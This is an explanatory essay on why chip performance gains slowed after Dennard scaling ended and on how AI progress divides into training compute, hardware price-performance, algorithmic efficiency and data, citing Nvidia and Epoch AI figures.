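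The explanation in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) starts from a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. Suppose that engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller and lower its voltage by the same factor. Then:

1. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, since 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2.
2. Each transistor switches 1.4 times faster, so the clock can run 1.4 times faster.
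3. Each switch takes 2.8 times less energy. The energy depends on the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), which falls 1.4-fold, and on the square of the voltage, which falls twofold.

The power that a chip draws is the number of transistors times the switching rate times the energy per switch. Each generation of chips doubled the number of transistors, multiplied the switching rate by 1.4 and divided the energy per switch by 2.8, so the power stayed the same (2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.8 = 1). Each generation could therefore do 2.8 times as much work without getting hotter.

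The rule failed because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor switches on at a certain threshold voltage, and even when it is off, a little current leaks through. This leakage grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. With thresholds around 0.8 volts, leakage was too small to matter. By the generation of chips called 90 nanometres, it had become a noticeable part of total power, so thresholds stopped falling and supply voltages almost stopped.

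At a constant voltage, the same shrinkage cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4. A chip with twice as many transistors and a clock 1.4 times faster then draws twice as much power as its predecessor. Air cooling can remove about 130 watts from a chip, and processors were already near that limit.

Clock speeds had also been rising because designers divided the work into ever smaller steps, which could not continue indefinitely. One clock step took 60 to 90 basic switching delays at the end of the 1980s, and only 12 to 25 in 2003–2004. Even smaller steps used more power and added little speed. This kind of design already used a lot of energy. On the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the older i486 and used 23 times as much power.

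Moore had said in 1995 that making things smaller improved everything at once, including speed, power use, reliability and cost. He meant this as praise, but the shared cause also made those improvements less independent than they looked. Density, speed and energy use all improved largely because transistors shrank. When the voltage stopped falling, progress on both speed and energy use slowed. A forecaster who had counted the three as separate sources of progress would have overestimated how well the trend could withstand the end of one of them.

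### Many processors instead of a faster one

Transistor density kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two simple cores can do more work than one complicated core using the same power, if the work can be divided between them.

The performance of a single processor had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years, but by the late 2010s it was growing by a few percent a year. Programs that had to run one step after another sped up much more slowly than before, while total throughput, the work done by all the cores together, kept growing quickly.

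How much a program gains from extra cores depends on the share of its work that can't be divided. If that share is s and there are n cores, the running time falls to

s + (1 − s)/n

of what it was. This is known as Amdahl's law, and it has the same form as Ferioli and colleagues' cost formula for gas turbines, with the indivisible work as the floor. If 10% of the work is indivisible, 64 cores make the program 8.8 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times faster.

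The floor matters less when people use extra cores to tackle bigger problems. If the divisible part of the work grows with the number of cores and the indivisible part stays the same, 64 cores can do about 58 times as much work in the time that one core took for the original problem. Neural networks suit this well because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and separate processors can handle separate portions. The end of faster clocks therefore hurt AI far less than it hurt ordinary software.

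The National Research Council warned in 2011 that power would also limit parallel chips within a decade. Simpler cores could reduce the energy per instruction by a factor of about 10 at most. The council recommended research on chips specialised for particular tasks, which in older comparisons had used around a thousand times less energy than general-purpose processors. Designing one cost $20–50 million, so few markets were large enough to pay for it, though AI later became one.

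### Density waves and the cost of each generation

The growth in density that made room for the extra cores was slower than before. Burg and Ausubel find that the last of their six S-shaped waves of growth, with its midpoint in 2008, took 9.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, while the earlier ones took 4.9 to 7.5 years.

They suggest that the flat stretches between waves have an economic cause as well as a technical one. Chip makers need time to sell products made with one method before they can pay for the next. Transistors shrank rapidly for only about two thirds of their history. They also note that chips kept getting larger, which seems to have offset some of the slowdown in density. Their main data end in 2013 and cover only Fairchild and Intel, so these data can't show whether other manufacturers have since started a new wave.

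If each wave of chip technology has to be paid for by the one before, the future of chips depends on sales as well as physics. In an optimistic version of this argument, better chips make better computer systems possible, better systems attract more users, and the users' money pays for the next generation of chips. When one technology matures, companies move to another, as they did from faster clocks to more cores. The history of the fastest computers fits this argument. They became about a trillion times faster between 1965 and 2015, doubling in speed roughly every 15 months, although chips improved in quite different ways at the start and end of that period.

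The cost of each generation of chips also rises exponentially. According to Moore, a typical machine for making chips cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would cost $12 million by the late 1990s. The newer machine processed about as many wafers per hour, but each wafer had 16 times the area, so the machine cost about 60 times as much for the same hourly output of silicon. New factories already cost over $2 billion. Manufacturers had made up for rising costs by wasting fewer chips and keeping their machines busier, but they could do little more of either.

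Sales therefore had to grow very fast, and Moore calculated how long they could. The industry accounted for about 0.1% of the world's output in 1986. On its existing trend, it would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025, and the whole economy by the middle of the century. Moore expected money to limit progress at least as much as engineering would. Hennessy (2020), a computer scientist, later listed a slower fall in transistor costs among the changes that had forced designers to rethink processors.

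As optimists argue, the end of one technique need not end the trend, and AI has brought in a large new group of buyers. But that doesn't mean sales will keep growing as fast as costs, and progress that depends on rising sales can slow once customers stop spending more each time.

### Where a thousandfold gain in AI chips came from

Nvidia designs the graphics processors that many AI systems run on. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, has split their progress into factors much as Moore did. Merritt (2023), in *Heeding Huang's Law*, reports Dally's figures for the ten years up to 2023, in which the performance of a single Nvidia chip running AI models rose about a thousandfold. The slides in Dally (2023), *Hardware for Deep Learning*, list about 4 trillion operations per second for the 2012 chip and about 4,000 trillion for the 2023 chip. A year later, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*,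 extended the split to a new chip five times as fast as the 2023 one.

| Source of the gain | 2012–2023 | 2012–2024 | Share of doublings, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon in one chip | none | 2× | 8% |
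| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× | 100% |

Better manufacturing, the factor behind Moore's law, contributed little. Performance doubled about once a year, but manufacturing alone would have doubled it only once in seven and a half years. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, points out that the spacing of the wires shrank by a factor of slightly less than three between the "28" and "4" nanometre processes, although their names differ by a factor of seven.

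Shorter number formats contributed most. In 2012 the chips stored each number in 32 bits (binary digits). Neural networks still work with rough arithmetic, so Nvidia moved to 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Halving the length of two numbers cuts the energy needed to multiply them to about a quarter, because each digit of one has to be combined with each digit of the other, as in long multiplication. The energy needed to move a number around the chip falls only by half.

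Specialised instructions removed a different kind of waste. Before a chip multiplies anything, it has to fetch an instruction and work out what it means, which took about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on Nvidia's chips. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third took only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy went on preparation. A later instruction performs 128 operations at once, using 110 picojoules for the operations and still 30 for preparation, so preparation takes a much smaller share of the energy.

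Sparsity works because many of the numbers in a trained neural network are close to zero. Nvidia's method sets two of every four numbers to zero, retrains the network a little to recover its accuracy, and skips the multiplications by zero.

The 5,000-fold total measures peak speed, and it treats a 4-bit operation in 2024 as equal to a 32-bit operation in 2012, which is fair only if AI models work equally well with both. It also counts multiplications that the chip skips. Real programs often fall short of the peak. Engineers made Nvidia's H100 chip 2.5 to 3 times faster on standard tests within six months of its release by improving only the software. The 2024 chip also uses about four times as much electricity as the 2012 one, since energy efficiency rose only 1,250-fold. The last doubling in speed came from putting two pieces of silicon in one package, which does little for hardware price-performance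 because it takes twice the silicon.

### Gains that can happen only once

Some of these improvements removed waste, which eventually runs out. Others, such as shrinking transistors, can be repeated for as long as physics and budgets allow. Nvidia's two largest factors, which supplied about 70% of the doublings, are mostly of the first kind.

Specialised instructions are the clearest example. If preparation takes 11% of the energy, eliminating it would improve efficiency by only about 12%, whereas the same change once improved it more than tenfold.

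Number formats can't shrink below one bit, the minimum needed to distinguish between two values. Going from 4 bits to 1 takes two more halvings. If each halving made the chip twice as fast, as the last one did according to Dally's figures, the total gain would be fourfold. If each brought the full fourfold saving in multiplication, the gain would be 16-fold. At the past rate of about one doubling a year, these gains would equal two to four years of progress.

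The model's accuracy may also drop long before numbers are shortened to one bit. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 different values, and Nvidia needed two extra techniques to make it usable. The first cuts off the few extreme values, so that the 16 available values lie closer together where most of the numbers are. Dally estimates that this makes four bits almost as good as six. The second gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale, which adds half a bit per number.

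He also says that one bit isn't quite the limit, because a code can average less than one bit per number. For instance, if 90% of a network's numbers are zero and the rest are one, a good code needs only about 0.47 bits for each. This saves memory and the energy used to move data. But it works only because such a network contains less information, and a network with too little information will do worse, so there is still a limit a little below one bit.

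Sparsity also has a limit. The present method keeps two of every four numbers. Keeping only one could double the speed again, but at some point too few numbers remain for the network to work. Better software can at most bring a chip up to its peak speed.

Moore's method gives a pessimistic forecast for AI chips. If every factor except manufacturing stopped improving, speed would double only every seven and a half years. Progress would probably be faster than that, because new factors can appear. Joining two pieces of silicon was not on the 2023 list of factors, but a year later it doubled speed. In 1975 Moore had good reason to be confident that nothing would replace cleverness as quickly, and he was right, but nobody has an equally good reason to rule out new tricks in AI chips.

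Nvidia's own expectations lie in between. In his 2024 slides, Dally expected about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and more efficient data movement, but he didn't say by when. That is 3.3 doublings, compared with 10.3 in the twelve years before. In his 2026 lecture, he said that the step beyond 4 bits would be harder than the earlier ones but that there was still room for "a bunch of doublings". Nvidia has an interest in optimism because it sells these chips, so his admission that the easy gains are gone deserves more weight than his confidence about further gains.

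### Chips in 2026

New manufacturing processes still improve chips, but Dally said in June 2026 that Nvidia was getting diminishing returns from them and relying more and more on design. He also thought that no alternative to silicon was competitive yet. The National Research Council correctly warned in 2011 that new kinds of transistor would take at least a decade to reach mass production.

Packaging, the way manufacturers connect pieces of silicon, now provides some of the gains that larger chips did in Moore's time. The machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at once, so Nvidia's Blackwell chip consists of two pieces of the maximum size, joined by a connection fast enough to make them behave as one. Nvidia then puts 72 of these chips in a cabinet, close enough together to link with short electrical cables. Manufacturers can keep adding silicon this way for some time,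 but each step needs more material and power, whereas shrinking transistors once made chips faster with almost no extra material or power.

Memory may be the next bottleneck. It already limits how fast a language model can write an answer. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all of the model's stored numbers from memory. A model with 100 billion numbers of 4 bits each takes up 50 gigabytes. Blackwell can read 8,000 gigabytes per second, or the whole model 160 times, so it can produce at most 160 tokens per second for one user, although its arithmetic units could handle tens of thousands.

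Operators reduce the mismatch between arithmetic and memory speed by serving many users at once, so the chip uses each number it reads for all of them. This makes answers cheaper but slower for each person, and the chip still has to read a separate record of each conversation. When the chip reads a question, it can process all the tokens together, so memory hardly limits that stage and a faster arithmetic unit still helps.

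How soon memory becomes the main limit depends partly on number formats. Between the H100 and Blackwell, peak arithmetic speed rose fivefold, while the speed of reading memory rose only 2.4-fold, from 3,400 to 8,000 gigabytes per second. But the numbers had also become half as long, so the chip could read more than four times as many of them per second, nearly matching the gain in arithmetic. Once number formats stop shrinking, neither arithmetic nor memory reading will get faster this way. Dally wants systems that produce 2,500 to 5,000 tokens per second for each user, compared with about 250 on Blackwell. Most of this tenfold or greater increase will have to come from faster memory and faster connections between chips.

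## How is AI progress divided into hardware, algorithms and data?

AI developers train each generation of models with far more computing than the last, partly because chips improve and partly because developers spend more money. They also find ways to get a better model out of the same amount of computing. Forecasters usually multiply these contributions together in one formula.

### Training compute

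Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a single training run,

training compute = spending × hardware price-performance

Training compute depends on spending, which is the cost of the chips for the length of the training run, and price-performance, which is how much computing a dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The price-performance of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. These rates are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, though they don't all cover the same years.

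Progress has been less steady than these averages imply. Price-performance hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The growth rate for training compute depends on which models one counts. In 2024, Epoch AI studied models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and found that growth had slowed to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. That figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold a year. Over five years, 4.2-fold annual growth multiplies training compute by about 1,300 and 3.3-fold growth by about 390, so including or excluding these two unusual models can change a forecast more than threefold.

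Some of the extra spending pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training times for leading language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

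### Effective compute

Suppose that last year a model needed 100 units of training compute to reach a certain test score, and a new model needs only 20. Algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold, and 100 units of compute now do the work of 500 of last year's units. Researchers call this adjusted amount effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write training compute as its two factors, so that effective compute grows each year by

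g_i × g_h × g_a

where g_i is the yearly growth in investment, g_h the growth in hardware price-performance, and g_a the growth from algorithms and data together. As with any product, the growth rates add when they are measured in doublings.

The table gives recent rates. The figure for algorithmic efficiency covers all stages of training and is Anson Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter from February 2026.

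| Part | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Uncertainty | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5× | 1.8 | None given | Recent years | Epoch AI |
| Training time (included in spending) | 1.4× | 0.5 | 1.3–1.5× (90% interval) | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.49× | 0.6 | None given | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute (spending × price-performance) | 5× | 2.3 | 4–6× (90% interval) | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
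| Algorithmic efficiency, including better data | 10× | 3.3 | 2–50× (80% interval) | Guess in early 2026 | Epoch AI |

Spending, hardware and algorithms together add 5.7 doublings of effective compute a year, or about a 50-fold increase. Hardware price-performance supplies a tenth of those doublings. Algorithmic efficiency supplies more than the other two combined, but its rate is by far the least certain. It accounts for about 30% of the growth at the low end of Ho's range and about 70% at the high end. Two forecasters who agree on every other rate can therefore expect very different slowdowns if algorithmic progress stops.

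### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can look up the prices and speeds of chips, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency. They estimate how much extra training compute would have improved a model on its own, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the Solow residual in economics, which is the part of a country's output growth that extra workers and machines don't account for. Economists count this residual as better technology, even though some of it may come from errors in the data.

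The simplest method is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it, and see how quickly the compute they needed fell. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk group, applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. The rate varied with the level of ability, with a median of 16-fold a year and an average of 60-fold using weights chosen by judgment. The paper's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The older and more familiar figure of about threefold a year comes from models of 2012–2023 and covers only the main training run.

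With so few models to compare, this method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve 244-million-fold in a year. Epoch AI gives this as an example of an estimate to ignore.

A statistical model uses more of the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proceeded in four steps:

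1. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, and converted them into a single ability score for each model. This made it possible to compare models that had taken different tests.
2. They assumed that ability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F, so that C = k · ln F + b. Here k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training recipe, meaning its algorithms and data.
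3. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models of different sizes with the same recipe, so the differences between them show the effect of compute. The average k was 0.168.
4. They used this k to calculate b for the leading models, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year.

A rise of 0.297 in b improves a model as much as multiplying its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is therefore that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, but the data from the three Llama families together are consistent with anything from 1-fold to 50-fold. The estimate is fourfold for Llama 2, with a k of 0.20, and 20-fold for Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12. A lower k leads to a higher estimate because, if extra compute adds less ability, more of the improvement must come from better recipes. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of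 the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

By the same numbers, about half of the gain in ability comes from compute. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, and fivefold annual growth in training compute contributes 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. The share is about a third with the k from Llama 3.1 and nearly 60% with the k from Llama 2.

By contrast, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute. They compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of compute from progress shared by all developers, the advantages of particular companies, and differences between individual models. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective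 between the first and last periods in their data, or about 3.5-fold a year.

Part of the disagreement comes from the models they compare. They measure frontier progress from Llama 2, the best model of 2022–2023 in their data, to GPT-4.5. But GPT-4 had come out in March 2023 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used about 25 times as much compute as Llama 2. Starting from the smaller model makes the growth in compute look larger, about 5,000-fold in under two years.

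Errors in the compute estimates also distort the residual. Developers seldom publish figures for their largest models, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. These put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times as many as Grok 4, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known training run. With these estimates, extra compute explains more than the whole improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 looks unusually inefficient. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the effect of compute shrinks by about a quarter and the apparent inefficiency by roughly half. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the website's estimates and still found that compute mattered most at the frontier.

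Their estimate of shared progress also appears to plateau. Nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the period from October 2023 to June 2024, and there was no further gain in the next nine months. But they had excluded reasoning models, which first came out in September 2024, because they lacked data on the computing these models use to answer questions. An analyst could easily mistake the plateau for the end of algorithmic progress, when the newest kind was missing from the data.

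Estimates differ partly because they mix two kinds of progress, shared progress and catching up with existing models. A developer can often match an existing model with little compute, for instance by distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the compute that major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. MIRI's high figures are for catching up, whereas Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models.

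Efficiency gains can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer's efficiency advantage was about sixfold in small experiments and 26-fold in experiments 30 times larger. A single yearly rate for algorithmic efficiency is therefore a simplification, and it may not hold if training compute stops growing.

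### Where data fits in

In many estimates, the training compute of a language model is

6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers that the model adjusts as it learns, and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The amount of data is thus already part of training compute. If a developer trains the same model on twice as much text, compute doubles. If the developer instead replaces the text with better text of the same length, compute doesn't change, and any improvement counts as algorithmic efficiency. Adding data to the formula as a separate factor would therefore count its quantity twice. To treat data separately, one has to split its quality off from the residual.

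The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that data quality accounts for most of the residual. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge points out that the Chinese model Qwen3 performs vastly better than Llama 2 with almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic text generated by other models, including many mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks.

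Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, needs another kind of data. Developers pay for environments where the model can practise, such as close copies of the Airbnb and Amazon websites, and for experts to write problems and example solutions. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. The spending term in the formula covers only chips, so improvements from purchased data count as algorithmic efficiency.

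Synthetic data also makes some compute easy to overlook. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with only 3% of its training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation also doesn't help a developer who already has the best model and wants a better one.

Millidge admits having no detailed evidence and proposes a test. Researchers would train a 2022 design and a 2025 design separately on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute each time, and see whether the newer design or the newer data made more difference.

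The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. All competitors use the same data and the same eight chips, so their gains come from better algorithms. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that they have cut the compute needed about 30-fold in total. Gundlach treats the contest as a stand-in for progress between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026, which works out at a 1.6-fold gain a year.

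Gundlach then used attempts to reproduce GPT-2 to estimate the effect of data. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the test results of its smallest version with less than a tenth of the text that OpenAI had probably used. Including this brings the total gain to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, and data accounts for about 40% of the doublings. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, so some of this gain came from using data better. Gundlach guesses that better text alone contributed only a two- to fourfold gain, or between an eighth and a quarter of the doublings.

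These figures are evidence against the strong version of Millidge's claim, at least for small models and general tests. Gundlach finds the claim more plausible for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Better data probably also matters more for the leading models of 2026, because developers now spend heavily on expert problems and environments, which GPT-2 did not have.

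The distinction between algorithms and data matters to forecasters because progress in each could slow for different reasons. New algorithms depend on researchers' ideas, while better data depends more on how much developers are willing to pay experts and on whether there are still important tasks that lack good training data.

### Dividing progress by stage

AI progress can also be split by when the computing happens. The main training run comes first, followed by reinforcement learning and other later training. After release, the model uses computing every time it answers a question. Each stage has its own hardware, algorithms and data. Ge and colleagues make a similar division, between a basic model and reasoning.

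The choice of split can change whether progress seems to have stalled. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Someone who followed only training compute would have seen a decline. But GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference of about a normal year's progress.

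The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that improvements increasingly come from the stages after the main training run, although larger main runs still help. The timing of benchmark gains is consistent with this. The top score on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

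Rates of improvement for reinforcement learning are hard to find because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models reached some scores in science and mathematics with roughly a tenth of the training compute that models without reasoning would have needed. That was a single jump, and nobody knows how often such jumps will happen. Anthropic has given an informal, unexplained figure of threefold a year for all techniques applied after the main training run.

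The evidence is better for running models than for training them, because companies publish their prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. For the most cost-effective models, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the paper looks only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps their prices close to cost. It then divides out the fall in hardware prices, which leaves an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year.

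The cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because the models were larger and produced much longer chains of reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, performance improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. About half of the progress on that test therefore came with higher spending on running the models, which the formula for effective compute leaves out.

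Their threefold estimate measures the compute needed to run a model, unlike the older threefold estimate, which is for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both, along with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The similar numbers are not three confirmations of one rate, because they don't all measure the same thing. A method can reduce the compute needed to run a model while increasing the compute needed to train it. Distillation, for example, takes extra compute before release but reduces the compute needed to use the model afterwards.

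Whether the efficiency of training AI models or of running them matters more depends on the question. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI could speed up AI research without more computing power. The answer depends on how much research a fixed set of chips can do, so the efficiency of running models matters more. Tadepalli combines one estimate for running models with three for training, and estimates that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. That rate causes more of the uncertainty in the result of Tadepalli's model than all the other inputs together.

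The split by stage also requires separate figures for hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips had evidently improved more at this kind of work than their arithmetic speed suggests. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how large developers divide their computing between research, training and use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). With several years of these estimates, forecasters could see whether growth has stopped or only moved to another stage.

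### Why effective compute doesn't measure ability

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. The same growth in effective compute can look like steady progress, acceleration or a plateau, depending on the scale used to measure the model's improvement.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. Ability on the scale of Ho and colleagues rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so it increases linearly, by about 0.57 units a year.

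They also found that time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, follow roughly

time horizon = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

C rises by 0.168 for each unit of the logarithm of effective compute, so the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.62. Thirtyfold annual growth in effective compute therefore makes the time horizon grow exponentially, by a factor of about eight each year. The formula is based on models up to 2025, and Ho and colleagues call this interpretation of their scale fairly speculative.

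Scores on a single benchmark behave differently because they can't go above 100%. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, under a standard rule for how models improve with scale. If better algorithms count the same as extra compute, the error rate in this example halves about every 16 months. A model that scores 80% would reach 90% after 16 months, 95% after 32 and 97.5% after 48. The yearly gain in points shrinks even though the inputs grow as fast as ever.

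Users can disagree for the same reason. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI programming assistants. One gives the assistant short tasks and checks each result, and will notice less and less improvement as the success rate approaches 100%. The other wants the assistant to work alone on the longest task it can manage, and will keep noticing improvement as long as effective compute grows.

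## Would a slowdown in computing power also slow the other parts of AI progress?

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute stopped growing, better algorithms would keep raising effective compute at their own pace, unless algorithmic progress itself depends on computing power. There are reasons to think it does. Some algorithms help mainly in large training runs, researchers need chips to test new ideas, and developers pay for chips, staff and data from the same budget.

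### How much dependence matters

Suppose a technology has three parts that multiply, and a forecaster expects each to double once a year, give or take half a doubling. The forecast for the whole is three doublings a year whether or not the parts depend on each other, but dependence makes that forecast less certain. If s is the standard deviation of each part's growth rate and r is the correlation between any two parts, the standard deviation of the total is

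s · √(3 + 6r)

At r = 0 the parts vary independently, so a gain in one often makes up for a shortfall in another. At r = 1 they always speed up and slow down together.

| Correlation between parts | Uncertainty of the total, compared with one part | Chance that the whole grows at less than half the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times | 4% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 times | 11% |
| 1 | 3 times | 16% |

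The last column assumes that growth rates follow a bell curve. A forecaster who treats the parts as independent when they move together underestimates the chance of a severe slowdown by a factor of four, and also underestimates the chance of unusually fast growth.

Of the components of AI progress, algorithmic efficiency has by far the least certain growth rate, so it accounts for most of the uncertainty about recent progress, whatever the correlation between the components. Dependence between them matters more for forecasts, because growth in compute could fall a long way, and the forecaster has to decide whether algorithmic progress would slow down too.

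### Algorithms that work best at large scale

By a familiar estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, or about 22,000-fold in total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to identify which inventions produced that gain. Its experiments start with a small, modern Transformer and replace one component at a time with an older version, such as the method for encoding word order or the procedure for adjusting the model's parameters. Each experiment measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same test result.

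Most of the components made training less than twice as efficient. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older long short-term memory (LSTM) design, made it 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times too small.

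The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute. But Transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 scaled almost identically, so those improvements help about as much in small runs as in large ones.

The table extends these trends to the compute that developers used in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of doublings | Does it grow with compute? |
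|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | 72% | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% | Yes |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% | No |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% | |

Until 2022, a common recipe put most additional compute into larger models. Later research found that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. The two recipes perform about equally well in small training runs but not in large ones.

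Some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress is therefore a result of growing compute. In the paper's example, a developer keeps using one Transformer design while increasing compute about fourfold a year. The design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year without any new invention, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. If compute stopped growing, the 63% annual growth would stop immediately, and a forecaster who had counted it as a separate source of progress would overestimate later progress.

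The evidence for this is an extrapolation from very small models, the largest of which had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models. The results also depend on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, which other researchers have studied much less at scale. However, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the explained gain when the difference between the scaling rates is 25% larger or smaller. The list of changes falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5 and stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

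Some algorithmic progress clearly doesn't need more compute, since competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun keep improving their results on the same eight chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that algorithmic progress for the main training run is 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. Measured in doublings, the small-scale rate is a little under half the large-scale rate, which gives a rough idea of how much progress might continue if compute stopped growing.

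Without large experiments, researchers could also miss new algorithms. An invention like the Transformer may look unimpressive in a small test, and some inventions might even do worse than existing methods until someone tries them in a large run.

### Can researchers make up for fewer experiments?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If compute became scarce, its researchers would have to run fewer or smaller experiments. They could partly make up for this by thinking harder about which ones to run. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If that elasticity is below one, experiments would become the bottleneck.

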